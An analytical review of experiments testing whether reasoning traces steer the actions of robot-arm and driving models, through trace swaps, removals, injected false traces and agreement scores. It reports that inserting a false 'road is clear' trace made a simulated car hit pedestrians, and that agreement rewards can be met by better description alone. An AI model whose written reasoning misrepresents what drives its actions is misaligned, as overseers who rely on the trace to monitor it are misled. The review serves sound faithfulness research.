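DeepThinkVLA reports a removal test under changed dynamics, where the robot's commands no longer have quite the effect they had in training. Success fell by 31.6 points for π0-FAST, which has no trace, and by 32.0 points for DeepThinkVLA after imitation alone. After DeepThinkVLA also practiced in simulation, its success fell by 24.4 points, or by 27.7 with the trace masked. The trace therefore accounts for 3.3 points of the 7.6-point improvement. The other 4.3 points remain without the trace, so more than half of the gain from practice in simulation apparently went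 into the policy as a whole.

On ordinary LIBERO tasks, DeepThinkVLA succeeds in 97.0% of runs, which leaves plenty of room for an edit to do damage.

### Swapping the names of objects

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) replaced only the object names in DeepThinkVLA's traces. Their software searches each trace for the names of 29 objects from the LIBERO tasks and replaces each name with another drawn at random, using the same substitute wherever the name recurs. After the swap, a trace for the task "turn on the stove" ends with the line "Turn the knob on the cream cheese." The software repeats the swap whenever the model writes a trace, so the true names never return during a run.

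The October 2026 version of the paper applies this swap to the trace, the instruction or both. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Goal, with 600 runs per cell.

| | Trace names the right objects | Trace names the wrong objects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct instruction | 97.3% | 76.5% |
| Instruction names the wrong objects | 59.3% | 11.5% |

In the top right cell, the model reads a correct instruction and an edited trace. In the bottom right cell, it reads a wrong instruction and writes its own trace from it, so the trace is wrong too. The most interesting cell is the bottom left, where the instruction is wrong but the experimenters insert the trace that the model would have written for the correct instruction.

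If the arm took its target from the trace alone, the top right cell would be as low as 11.5% and the bottom left as high as 97.3%. If it took its target from the instruction alone, the reverse would hold. Both cells lie in between. Inserting the correct trace raised success by 47.8 points, from 11.5% to 59.3%, with improvement on all ten tasks. If the trace made no difference, the chance of improvement on every task would be about one in a thousand.

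Before running the bottom left condition, Trinh and colleagues registered a prediction that the correct trace would almost fully compensate for the wrong instruction, leaving success only 5 to 15 points below normal. They also specified that a gap as large as the one caused by a wrong trace would count against the prediction. The gap was 38.0 points, compared with 20.8 for the wrong trace, and they reported the prediction as falsified. The trace and the instruction are both sources of the target, but the experiment does not establish which is stronger. Success was 17.2 points lower with a wrong instruction than with a wrong trace, but the researchers had calculated beforehand that ten tasks would give only a 39% chance of detecting such a difference, and they drew no conclusion from it.

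Part of the recovery may come from removing a wrong trace. The swap changes the nouns in the instruction but leaves the verbs, and only one task in this suite begins with "turn on" and only one with "push". A robot given the instruction "turn on the milk" and no trace might well turn on the stove. In the published results for each task, the recovery averages 66 points for the four tasks that begin with "turn on", "push" or "open", and 36 points for the six that begin with "put". This is only a hint because there are just ten tasks, and a verb that agrees with the inserted trace could also help in other ways. Trinh and colleagues point out that a run with a wrong instruction and an empty trace would settle the question.

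### Why LIBERO-Goal

Editing the words can change what the robot does only in tasks where the words matter. Trinh and colleagues read the specification files for all forty tasks in the four LIBERO suites and found that the suites differ a good deal in how much the words matter. The last two columns show how many points the name swap lowered the success rate in an earlier round of their experiments, first when made in the instruction and then when made in the trace alone.

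| Suite | What the words decide | Swap in the instruction | Swap in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which of ten goals to pursue in one and the same scene | 85.2 | 19.3 |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls goes on the plate | 36.0 | 6.2 |
| Long | Very little, since eight of the nine scenes have only one task | 32.5 | 4.7 |
| Object | Which item goes in the basket, though each scene has only one task | 22.3 | 3.2 |

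In the Goal suite, the same cabinet, stove, bowl, plate, cream cheese and wine bottle are always in view, so the robot cannot infer its task from the image. In the Object suite, the model can learn that a particular arrangement of groceries always goes with the tomato sauce. When the instruction named the wrong item, the model still put the correct item for that scene in the basket in 76% of runs.

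The trace costs follow the same order as the instruction costs, which suggests that the small figures outside Goal reflect the tasks as much as the model. A tester who tried the swap only on Object would conclude that DeepThinkVLA practically ignores its trace. (The earlier version of the paper explained the small loss on Object differently, by saying that the swap never touches the basket. But "basket" is on the list of 29 names.)

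Combining a wrong instruction with a correct trace would be informative on the other suites too. Trinh and colleagues ran this combination on all four suites but report results only for Goal. They had rebuilt their software since the earlier round, and a comparison of the two set-ups showed small differences, so under their own rules they could not compare results across them. They repeated the missing conditions only for Goal.

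### Other kinds of edit

The earlier round also tried several edits that leave the instruction correct. The figures are changes in success, in points.

| Edit to the trace | All four suites | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Swap every object name | −8.3 | −19.3 |
| Replace all tokens with random ones | −5.3 | −16.5 |
| Replace half of the tokens | within 1 | −4.4 |
| Put the sentences in random order | within 1 | within 2 |
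| Reverse direction words (left, right, top, bottom, open, close) | within 1 | within 2.5 |
| Have a language model write a plausible but wrong plan | −0.5 | within 4 |

So neither the order of the sentences nor the words for directions affect what the arm does. The model can presumably locate the drawer from the camera image, so it doesn't need the word "left". The order of steps within the plan might matter more for a robot that has to keep track of what it has done, but these tasks rarely require that.

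Oddly, the plausible wrong plans barely hurt the robot's performance, even though the 70-billion-parameter language model that wrote them was told to reverse directions, name the wrong target and suggest a bad approach. The earlier version of the paper explains that a plausible plan still mentions objects in the scene, and that the arm needs those names. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the rendered episodes described below, in which the robot failed precisely when the edited trace named something it could see. Perhaps the rewritten plans often kept the right target somewhere in the text. Counting how many did would help test this.

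Another edit, which used filler text, barely reduced performance. According to the earlier version, the filler replaced the entire trace, but according to the October version, it was appended to the trace and left all the names in place. If the filler replaced every word, the result would mean that the model can do without its trace whenever the instruction is correct, and that wrong names hurt performance because they mislead the model. The result would mean very little if the edit only appended a few meaningless words.

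### Substituting correct reasoning, nonsense and nothing

The other study, *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026), did remove the trace. It mainly concerns a monitor that corrects a model's reasoning as the model writes it. The corrections made DeepThinkVLA's traces more accurate but did not make its runs more successful. To find out why, the researchers replaced the traces outright. They ran the same 100 episodes under eight conditions, always with the correct instruction. Four of the edits each invert one type of claim. An inverted grasp claim, for example, changes "is now holding" to "is now not holding".

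| Trace | Success | Change, with 95% interval | Edited chunks with a different gripper command |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 86.0% | | |
| Correct reasoning | 89.0% | +3 (−2 to 8) | 19.1% |
| Grasp claims inverted | 87.0% | +1 (−4 to 6) | 26.7% |
| Object names inverted | 87.0% | +1 (−5 to 7) | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims inverted | 88.0% | +2 (−3 to 8) | 24.2% |
| Choice of action inverted | 91.0% | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.8% |
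| Gibberish | 90.0% | +4 (−1 to 9) | 22.2% |
| No trace | 91.0% | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.6% |

All seven replacements did at least slightly better than the model's own traces. This is weak evidence against using traces at all, because every row is compared with the same 100 runs, and slightly bad luck in those runs would produce the whole pattern. For most of the edits, the intervals are consistent with either a small benefit or a small harm, but they make it unlikely that correct reasoning helps much more than gibberish here.

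The last column shows that the trace has some connection to the arm's actions. Depending on the edit, the gripper command changed in 18.6% to 26.7% of the edited chunks. But the changes had little to do with what the edits meant. Changing "grasp" to "release", the most direct order one can give a gripper, changed fewer commands than gibberish did. Karnik and colleagues also measured how far the gripper advanced towards the object that the task required. An arm that followed an inverted object name should advance less, but it advanced 0.5 mm farther, with an interval that includes zero. The largest difference for any edit was 1.3 mm.

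They call the missing property actionability, meaning that correcting the reasoning changes behaviour in the intended direction. Neither of their two measures is perfect. One compares gripper commands with those in the original run, but once a single chunk differs, the arm is in a slightly different place, and that alone may make the gripper close slightly earlier or later. Some of the 18.6% is probably due to this drift. The other measure, the average advance towards the object, may be too low if it includes chunks in which the gripper is already holding the object and can't get any closer. Comparing two chunks from the same saved scene would avoid both problems.

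### How far the two studies can be reconciled

The 47.8-point recovery in one study and the lack of a detectable effect in the other don't conflict, because the studies tested different conditions. The recovery occurs when the instruction is wrong and only the trace names the right objects. In the other study, Karnik and colleagues never changed the instruction, so a correct trace repeated information the model already had, and it is not very surprising that the model could do without it.

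The studies also agree on most of the individual edits. In both, reversing spatial words made no measurable difference. Karnik and colleagues also report that claims about the grasp and the choice of action don't steer the arm, and nothing in Trinh and colleagues' study contradicts this. The studies disagree about object names. When the instruction was correct and the names were swapped, Trinh and colleagues measured a loss of 8.3 points over all four suites, while Karnik and colleagues measured a gain of 1 point, with an interval that rules out a loss of more than 5.

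The choice of suite could explain only part of this. The small losses outside Goal are mostly compatible with the later study, since 3.2 and 4.7 points lie inside its interval and 6.2 lies just outside. The larger loss on Goal is harder to reconcile. Karnik and colleagues don't state how their 100 episodes divide among the suites. If they took about a quarter from each, as in their larger evaluation of 1,509 episodes, the expected loss based on the earlier results would be 8.3 points. Goal tasks would have to make up only about 2% of the episodes for the expected loss to fall to 5 points.

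Chance could explain another part of the difference. The 8.3-point estimate has an interval of 4.8 to 12.2, which just touches the other estimate's interval. If we treat the two estimates as independent, they differ by about two and a half standard errors. That is a large difference to attribute to chance, but 100 episodes is a small sample, and a loss confined to 25 of them is easy to miss.

The edits also differ. Trinh and colleagues replace every name in every trace, so a stove, a cabinet and a bowl may become milk, a book and a moka pot in one paragraph. Karnik and colleagues invert one type of claim and leave traces without such a claim unchanged. Replacing every name may lower performance partly because it makes the text strange. Random tokens lowered performance on Goal almost as much as the swap did (16.5 points versus 19.3), so this explanation remains possible. But gibberish did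 no harm in the later study, whereas random tokens lowered performance by 5.3 points overall in the earlier one and, as Trinh and colleagues report, by 11.4 points in a test by the model's own developers. The later study found smaller effects overall, which suggests that the studies also differ in their episodes or in how the text enters the model, not just in their replacement words.

The checkpoint is a less likely cause, because both groups used the version trained by practice in simulation. Trinh and colleagues did not record which revision of the developers' code they copied, so an exact match is impossible to confirm. The benchmark may also differ. Karnik and colleagues ran their other robot-arm tests on LIBERO-Plus, with changed textures, changed lighting and distracting objects, and the 86% success rate suggests that these 100 episodes come from there too. If anything, visual disturbances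 should make a trace more useful, but nobody has tested that.

I would claim only that DeepThinkVLA can take its target from the trace, that it does so mainly when the instruction doesn't specify one, and that the trace's plan for the hand has little effect on its actions.

One experiment could show whether the trace also affects the robot's actions when the instruction is correct. Because the ten Goal tasks share a scene, a tester can let the model write a trace for "put the bowl on the plate", then give it that trace with the instruction "turn on the stove". The tester repeats this for every chunk so that the trace stays current as the scene changes. This trace is fluent, names only objects that are present and describes a goal the robot can reach. The simulator can check both goals at the end. If the robot often puts the bowl on the plate, the trace directs the arm even against a correct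 instruction. If it nearly always turns on the stove, a correct instruction overrides the trace. Control runs would insert either the model's own trace for the stove instruction or an empty trace. With 600 runs per condition, as in the earlier study, an effect of 20 points would be easy to detect. The tester could also run both groups' edits on the same episodes for comparison.

### Ways in which an edit can mislead

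**The edit changes the format as well as the content.** DeepThinkVLA puts one marker before its trace and another after it. When Trinh and colleagues removed a trace and reinserted it, their software added both markers without removing the originals, so each marker appeared twice in the model's input. This happened only in the two conditions with inserted traces. The extra markers contain no information about stoves or bowls, so they cannot explain why the robot recovers its goal. But they may have lowered success, in which case the 20.8 and 38.0 points are too large and the 47.8 points too small.

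The only check on this covers a single action. Inserting the model's own trace with the doubled markers changed the first action by at most 0.024, in a case where the largest component of the arm's movement was 0.092. The earlier version of the paper describes the two actions as nearly identical, which overstates their similarity. Wei and colleagues found that numbering and stray punctuation alone lowered another model's performance by 28 points. Inserting the unedited trace throughout whole episodes would have measured the effect of the route directly, and it is probably the easiest control to add to a test of this kind.

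**A robot that fails the original instruction may have followed the edited trace.** The success rates above count only the goal in the original instruction, so a robot that carries out the edited trace perfectly gets the same score as one that freezes. Trinh and colleagues looked more closely at five episodes of "turn on the stove" with a correct instruction and an edited trace. In three of them, the trace named an object that wasn't in the scene (a basket, a moka pot or milk), and the robot turned on the stove. In the other two, the trace named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it and left the stove off.

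This is the closest either study comes to showing an arm follow an edited trace. Five episodes prove little, since the two failures would coincide with the two visible objects one time in ten by chance. If the pattern holds, the average loss understates the trace's influence, because most of the 29 names refer to objects that aren't in the Goal scene, and the robot may ignore those names.

Average step counts can be similarly misleading, because a failed run continues to the limit of 300 steps. The earlier version reports that runs with swapped names took an average of 159 steps instead of 117, and interprets the increase as hesitation, even in runs that succeed. If these averages include failed runs, the additional failures alone account for about 37 of the 42 extra steps.

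Each cell of the October experiment has 600 runs, but they come from only ten tasks, and the results vary widely between tasks. Inserting the correct trace recovered 86.7 points for "turn on the stove" and 10.0 points for "put the wine bottle on the rack". Inserting the wrong trace lowered performance by 40 points on the stove task but did not lower it on "put the bowl on top of the cabinet". The simulation is also deterministic, so repeating an episode from the same starting position gives the same result. More starting positions would make each task's figure more precise, but only more tasks would show how far the average applies to tasks outside the suite. Whether it applies to other models is a separate question. Trinh and colleagues claim their figures only for this model, which they chose because its trace is plain text that can be replaced before the model computes its actions.

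### Editing pictures and marks

I found no equivalent test on predicted images or image marks, though one may exist. The closest experiments replace the model's own plan with a correct one, as Gao and colleagues did to measure instruction following. These experiments cannot show whether the arm would also follow a wrong plan.

A test would not be hard to design for CoT-VLA, which plans by predicting an image of the near future. The replacement images can come from existing recordings of different tasks in the same scene, such as those in LIBERO-Goal, so they need no editing. The tester instructs the model to turn on the stove, then replaces its predicted image with a real frame in which the gripper has moved towards the bowl, taken from a recording with a similar starting position. The model was trained with real future frames in place of predicted ones, so the replacement matches the training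 format. As a control, the tester uses a frame from a recording of the correct task.

Marks on the image allow an even finer test. The tester can shift the planned gripper path by any amount, such as one, two or four grid squares, then check whether the gripper's real path shifts by the same distance (7, 14 or 28 pixels), as it should if the arm follows the plan. A text plan can't be changed gradually like this, because there is no halfway point between "bowl" and "plate".

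## Removing the reasoning from driving models

A driving model usually receives the car's speed, its recent path and a route command such as "turn left", along with camera images. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), for example, gave NVIDIA's open driving model Alpamayo 1.5 16 readings of the car's motion over 1.6 seconds and the route as a short sentence.

These inputs alone predict much of the next trajectory, because a car can't change its speed or direction instantly. In one recorded example, a car moves at 3.7 metres per second into a gentle left-hand curve. If we assume constant velocity, the predicted position three seconds later is off by 2.6 metres. If we also continue the sideways trend of the previous three seconds, the error falls to 1.4 metres, without any information about the road. The recent path of a robot arm gives much less information about whether it should fetch the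 bowl or the plate.

A driving model can therefore score well without using its images or its reasoning trace. To interpret a removal test, we need to know how much the model's score drops without the trace and how much it drops without the other inputs.

### The DriveMind data and models

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *More Than Meets the Eye?* using their DriveMind data set, which is also the source of the example above. It contains about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of real drives with records of lane layouts and traffic lights. The samples cover 61 types of situation, and the number drawn from each type is proportional to the square root of its frequency, so a type that is 100 times as common as another gets only ten times as many samples.

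Each sample contains images from eight cameras and text giving three "priors": the car's current state, its past states and its navigation goal. The model has to write a trace and then the car's positions and velocities for the next three seconds. The trace describes the lanes, lights, signs, weather and nearby road users, and ends with a driving decision.

GPT-4.1 wrote the traces from correct data about the scene and the path the human driver went on to take, with an instruction to write as if it were predicting. As with the robot-arm data, the explanation came after the movement. Reviewers rejected two of the roughly 5,000 samples they checked, so the traces fit the recorded drives well.

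Song and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, on data with different parts missing. They repeated the main comparisons with LLaVA-1.6 and OmniDrive. They also trained some models with reinforcement learning on 1,000 new samples, rewarding accurate positions, accurate velocities and the right output format.

### Removing the trace and removing the priors

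The test used 200 scenarios from each of 14 types. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the recorded one. For the closed-loop score, the model drives a simulated car while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The table gives results for the three-second plans.

| Qwen model trained with | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE | Collisions |
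|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and trace | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m | 2.15% |
| Images and priors | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m | 2.55% |
| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m | 2.45% |
| Images and trace, priors without past states | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m | 5.09% |
| Images and trace, navigation goal only | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m | 5.27% |
| Images and trace, no priors | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m | 6.58% |

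Removing the reasoning trace made almost no difference. The collision rate rose by 0.4 points, or about 11 scenarios in 2,800. Removing the priors lowered the score by 38 points in the open-loop test and 13 in the closed-loop test.

The model without images did about as well as the full model, even in scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross (95.06 against 95.27 in the closed-loop test). Presumably the car has already stopped in many of these scenes, so a model that continues the car's current motion would keep it stopped. Removing the priors lowered the open-loop score by 47 points in hard scenarios but only 19 in simple ones.

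Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the full model's scores, to 92.25 and 91.74. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning without the priors made the original Qwen model worse, but only its open-loop score fell, from 31.50 to 27.84. Its closed-loop score rose from 36.99 to 55.44.

Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning trace is a by-product of training and that the model plans mainly from the priors. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

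### Does a small drop show that the trace has no effect?

The first two rows of the table come from separately trained networks, so, like the TacitVLA results, they don't show that a network ignores the trace it generates.

The priors may also hide the trace's contribution. Song and colleagues removed the trace from models that had the priors, and the priors from models that had the trace, but they report no model that lacked both. If such a model scored 45 in the open-loop test, the trace would add almost ten points without the priors and none with them. DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm model, showed a similar pattern, with a correct trace helping most when the instruction was wrong.

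In one experiment, they did change the trace at run time, replacing the driving decision at its end with an incompatible one from another scene and letting the model continue. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. This experiment is better evidence for the hypothesis than the removal test because the network stays the same.

Still, the edit left the scene description in place, and the open-loop score is too coarse to detect small effects. A three-second plan counts as a miss only if some point is more than 6 metres from the recorded path, and the average error in a scenario can reach 8 metres before it lowers the score. If the new decision moved the planned path by a metre, the score would usually stay the same. But a plan that fully followed the new decision would often fail. At 10 metres per second, braking at 3 metres per second squared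 instead of driving on leaves the car 13.5 metres short after three seconds. The result makes it unlikely that the model generally follows its written decision, but a smaller influence remains possible. Measuring how far the planned endpoint moved would have been more informative.

Song and colleagues also measured how the model distributes its attention while it writes the trajectory. For each earlier part of the sequence, they calculated its share of the total attention from all trajectory tokens. In the final layer, the priors received 27.0%, the trace 19.4% and the images 1.8%, which they take as support for their hypothesis. But the trace received more attention than the priors in the shallow layer (17.1% against 11.5%) and the middle layer (21.1% against 17.9%). The trace is much longer than the priors, though, so each of its tokens gets less attention on average.

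Neither low nor high attention to the trace would settle whether it affects the output. An attention weight measures how strongly one token draws on another, not how much that changes the output. Attention to a long trace could be low overall even if the output depends on one word in it, such as "stop".

**Small changes to the priors.** Another test adds a false sideways velocity to the car's stated motion, equal to a fraction δ of its speed v. It then compares the planned endpoint before the change, p, with the endpoint after it, p̃:

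relative deviation = ‖p − p̃‖ / (δ · v · T)

T is the length of the plan, here three seconds. For a car at 10 metres per second and δ = 0.1, the false velocity is 1 metre per second, which would carry the car 3 metres sideways. If the endpoint moves by exactly 3 metres, the relative deviation is 1. In 300 scenarios, the model trained with traces and reinforcement learning gave these results:

| δ | Average shift of the endpoint | Relative deviation |
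|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 0.10 | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
| 0.30 | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

GPT-4o, which had no special training for this task, shifted its endpoint by 2.55 metres at δ = 0.1, with a relative deviation of 1.35.

Song and colleagues argue that a model that relied on its images and trace would barely react to the false velocity. I think that expectation is too strong, because the images are stills from a single moment and don't show velocity directly. A sensible planner should therefore give some weight to the stated velocity. But the shift was twice as large as the false velocity would produce, so the test does reveal a fault, though it doesn't test the trace directly.

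In their other, more informative probe, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path, so that a move left became a move right, and left the current state and the images unchanged. The planned manoeuvre changed direction to match the mirrored path, even though the trace still supported the original turn in every output they inspected by hand.

Together these results support only the narrower claim that the models can do without a trace when they have the priors, and tend to follow the priors when the two conflict. Song and colleagues go further and call the disconnect fundamental to current training methods. However, none of their rewards depended on whether the trajectory agreed with the trace. When they added a reward for mentioning the relevant lights, signs and road users, the endpoint still shifted by 5.77 metres at δ = 0.1.

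### How NVIDIA ties the trace to the trajectory

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model whose training does include such a reward. The model reads camera images and the car's recent motion, with an optional route command. It writes a reasoning trace, and an action head then uses flow matching to produce accelerations and curvatures for 64 points over 6.4 seconds. The action head reads the backbone's keys and values for the images and the car's motion as well as for the trace, so it can produce a trajectory without using the trace, as in the robot-arm models.

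The training traces follow a format called Chain of Causation. According to the paper, earlier driving data often contained vague advice, irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, or events that had not happened yet. NVIDIA's labelling procedure tries to prevent this:

1. Find the moment of decision, typically half a second before the car reacts.
2. List the factors that could matter, such as a pedestrian at a crossing, using only the two seconds before that moment.
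3. Use the next six seconds to identify what the driver decided. The labeller picks at most one of seven decisions about speed and one of eight about steering.
4. Write a short trace that links the decision to the listed factors.

The data set has 700,000 video segments. AI models label most of the data, and the paper puts the human-verified share at roughly 10%.

These labels give a reason for the human driver's action, again chosen after the fact, and they don't make the model's own trajectory depend on the trace.

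The reinforcement-learning stage addresses this more directly. Software converts the predicted trajectory into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the reasoning trace. The reward is 1 if the two agree on both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software can't interpret the trace. For example, the reward is 0 if the trace describes stopping for a pedestrian but the trajectory speeds up. A second reward depends on how well the trace agrees with a reference trace, as graded from 0 to 5 by a large reasoning model, and a third depends on the quality of the trajectory. The paper reports that reinforcement learning improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%.

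A model can earn the agreement reward by letting the trace determine the trajectory or by getting better at describing a trajectory it would have chosen anyway. The reward is the same in both cases, so the 37% doesn't show that the trajectory depends more on the trace. In addition, the reinforcement learning works with trajectories written as tokens, but the flow-matching head produces the trajectories at run time.

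Reasoning traces did improve accuracy in NVIDIA's tests. The figures are for half-billion-parameter models that all received the route command and the car's recent motion. They give the average displacement error (ADE) of the best of six predicted trajectories.

| Scenes and length of plan | Trained without traces | Trained with traces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 seconds | 0.262 m | 0.254 m |
| Ordinary, 6 seconds | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
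| Difficult, 3 seconds | 0.315 m | 0.290 m |
| Difficult, 6 seconds | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |

The gain is largest in difficult scenes and in six-second plans, where the car's current motion is a poorer guide to its path. This may be one reason Song and colleagues found no gain, since their plans covered only three seconds. But NVIDIA also compared separately trained models, so the gain could come from training alone.

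### Replacing the trace in VLADriveBench

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, tests whether a trace affects the trajectory by replacing the traces of three driving models and keeping all other inputs fixed. The models are ORION, which answers three questions about the scene before it plans, and two generations of NVIDIA's model, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1.5 has a backbone of 8.2 billion parameters and an action head of 2.3 billion. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as having the same architecture as R1 with a stronger backbone, more training data and reinforcement learning for agreement between trace and action. They treat the released version of R1 as lacking this reinforcement learning.

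The tests ran in the driving simulator CARLA, mostly on empty roads, so that no real obstacle could explain a reaction. As a control, the researchers removed each model's own trace and reinserted it using the same method as for the edited traces. The planned path stayed the same, apart from differences of under 2 millimetres in ORION. The DeepThinkVLA experiments largely lacked this control.

The table shows how much farther (+) or less far (−) the car planned to travel after each replacement. The plans cover the next three seconds for ORION and the next two for the Alpamayo models.

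| Inserted trace | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.172 m | +0.051 m | +0.083 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian | +0.187 m | −0.043 m | −0.346 m |
| Stop for a stationary car | (not tested) | −0.066 m | −0.391 m |

ORION planned to go farther after an order to stop. Its reasoning trace affected the trajectory, but the meaning of the words had little influence. One trace that ORION wrote itself shortened the planned path by 0.426 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.417 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated to the same length shortened it by 0.818 metres. Removing ORION's trace might well change the trajectory, and a tester could easily mistake that change for evidence that the model follows its reasoning.

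The Alpamayo models reacted in the right direction. The shifts look small, but they add up when the simulated car follows each new plan. After 5.9 seconds with the "stationary car" trace, Alpamayo 1.5 had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal (95% interval 17.1 to 23.0). The "accelerate" trace made no clear difference in this test, but it did on another route. In all four normal trials on that route, the car failed to finish because its traces described speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. With the "accelerate" trace, it finished every time.

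Nguyen and colleagues then placed real obstacles on the road and gave Alpamayo 1.5 a false reasoning trace describing the road as clear. The car always stopped without the false trace, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the false trace had no effect. The images apparently override the trace when the obstacle is large and obvious, although four trials per condition are too few to show where the threshold lies.

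These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real driving, so CARLA's simulated images are unfamiliar to them, and a model that interprets its images poorly may rely more on text. Nguyen and colleagues call the measured sizes upper bounds. They expect the effects to go in the same direction on real images, which is plausible, but they couldn't test it.

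### Do newer models depend more on what they write?

Alpamayo 1.5 depended more on its trace than R1 did in these tests. Its reaction was 1.6 times as large as R1's for the order to accelerate, 8 times for the pedestrian and 6 times for the stationary car. The paper's text gives a range of three to five times, which doesn't match its own tables. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but the backbone and the training data also changed. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the agreement reward.

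Two generations of one model family are also too few to establish a general trend. The study doesn't include the 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, which Pipeline's *NVIDIA Launches Alpamayo 2 Super Open Reasoning Model for Robotaxis* describes as NVIDIA's most powerful open reasoning model so far. The results for Alpamayo 1.5 and the DriveMind models aren't directly comparable, because Song and colleagues measured scores after replacing a decision, while Nguyen and colleagues measured distances.

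The more a model's actions depend on its reasoning trace, the more useful the trace is as an explanation, but the more its mistakes affect the driving. Such mistakes are common. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general vision-language models on questions about causes and effects in traffic scenes, and four of the thirteen did worse than random guessing. The driving models also scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than general models with the same language backbone, so training a model to drive can make its reasoning about traffic worse.

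## Scoring whether observation, reasoning and action agree

Editing a reasoning trace requires access to the model and many runs. Another test needs only a record of the model's inputs, written reasoning and planned actions, which a person or another model checks for contradictions. For example, if a driving model generates text about slowing down for a pedestrian but plans to keep its speed, the text can't explain the plan.

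Foutter and colleagues turned this kind of reading into a score in July 2026, and then trained a driving model to raise it.

### Five pairs to compare

Their planner always writes in the same order. It describes the scene, justifies a move, and names a manoeuvre from a fixed list, with one entry for speed and one for steering. It then outputs 24 positions that cover the next six seconds. Here is an invented output for a car that travels at 30 km/h while a pedestrian steps onto a crossing ahead:

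- Scene: a pedestrian is stepping onto the crossing, and the rest of the road is clear.
- Justification: the car slows down to let the pedestrian cross.
- Manoeuvre: yield, lane keeping.
- Trajectory: 50 metres straight ahead in six seconds.

| Pair | Comparison | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Image and scene | The camera shows the pedestrian and an otherwise clear road | 1 |
| Scene and justification | A pedestrian on the crossing is a reason to slow down | 1 |
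| Justification and manoeuvre | Slowing down for someone is yielding | 1 |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | A car that yields doesn't cover 50 metres at constant speed | 0 |
| Justification and trajectory | The text describes slowing down, but the speed stays at 30 km/h | 0 |

The score of the whole trace is the product of the five marks:

score = c₁ · c₂ · c₃ · c₄ · c₅ = 1 · 1 · 1 · 0 · 0 = 0

The average of this trace's five marks would be 0.6, even though the trace describes the trajectory incorrectly. If the car slowed to walking pace before the crossing, all five marks and the score would be 1.

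The two pairs that involve the trajectory usually fail together. But the manoeuvre "follow lead vehicle" fits both a rising and a falling speed, so a trajectory that speeds up can match it and still contradict the justification that the car in front is braking.

The paper defines the second pair as a comparison between the justification and the written scene. But Gemini, which supplied the labels, was prompted to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the written scene. A justification based on a cyclist missing from the written scene can therefore pass if the camera image shows the cyclist. The results below use the comparison with the image.

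### Agreement without dependence

Foutter and colleagues argue that agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. It is necessary because, if the trace reflected how the model reached its action, each part would be the reason for the next, so the parts would have to fit together. This reasoning applies to a trace as an explanation, but a trace can influence the action without agreeing with it. ORION's trace, for example, changed its planned path in ways that depended little on what the words meant.

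Agreement isn't sufficient to show that the reasoning trace drives the action. For example, a car might already be braking behind a queue at a red light. The action head uses the car's recent motion to continue braking, while the language part uses the image to write that the light is red, that the car should stop, and that the manoeuvre is "stop". All five pairs agree and the score is 1. But if the trace were changed to "the light is green, keep going", the car would still brake, because the action head never used the text.

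Foutter and colleagues call their score behavioural because it judges only the outputs. Mechanistic faithfulness would require that the computation behind the action actually ran through the trace. (The vocabulary varies. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, use "behavioural" for whether a trace reflects the decision process, and "perceptual" for whether it matches the image.)

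The same limit applies to robot arms. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* describes a checker that searches a trace for object names, directions and words such as "grasp", and compares them with the movement at each time step. A disturbance in the camera image affects both the trace and the action through the same internal vectors. If the model mistakes the plate for the bowl, it may write "bowl" and reach for the plate, which would look consistent to any checker that doesn't examine the image independently.

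Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) measured both agreement and dependence in the same models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. For agreement, they took outputs whose reasoning trace specifies left or right and checked whether the planned path ended on that side. For dependence, they changed the trace's meaning and measured how far the path moved, then subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The table shows results for two models on the same set of recorded drives.

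| | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Path ends on the stated side | 66 of 74 (89%) | 71 of 155 (46%) |
| Average shift after edits to the meaning | 0.04 to 0.26 m | 0.48 to 0.64 m |
| Average shift after blanking the cameras | 2.58 m | 3.28 m |

Changing the meaning of AutoVLA's trace barely moves its path, and removing the trace moves it more (0.67 m). The meaning of the text has more effect on the path in Alpamayo 1.5, even though that model often seems inconsistent. Judged by agreement alone, AutoVLA would look far more trustworthy. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could account for both its trace and its path.

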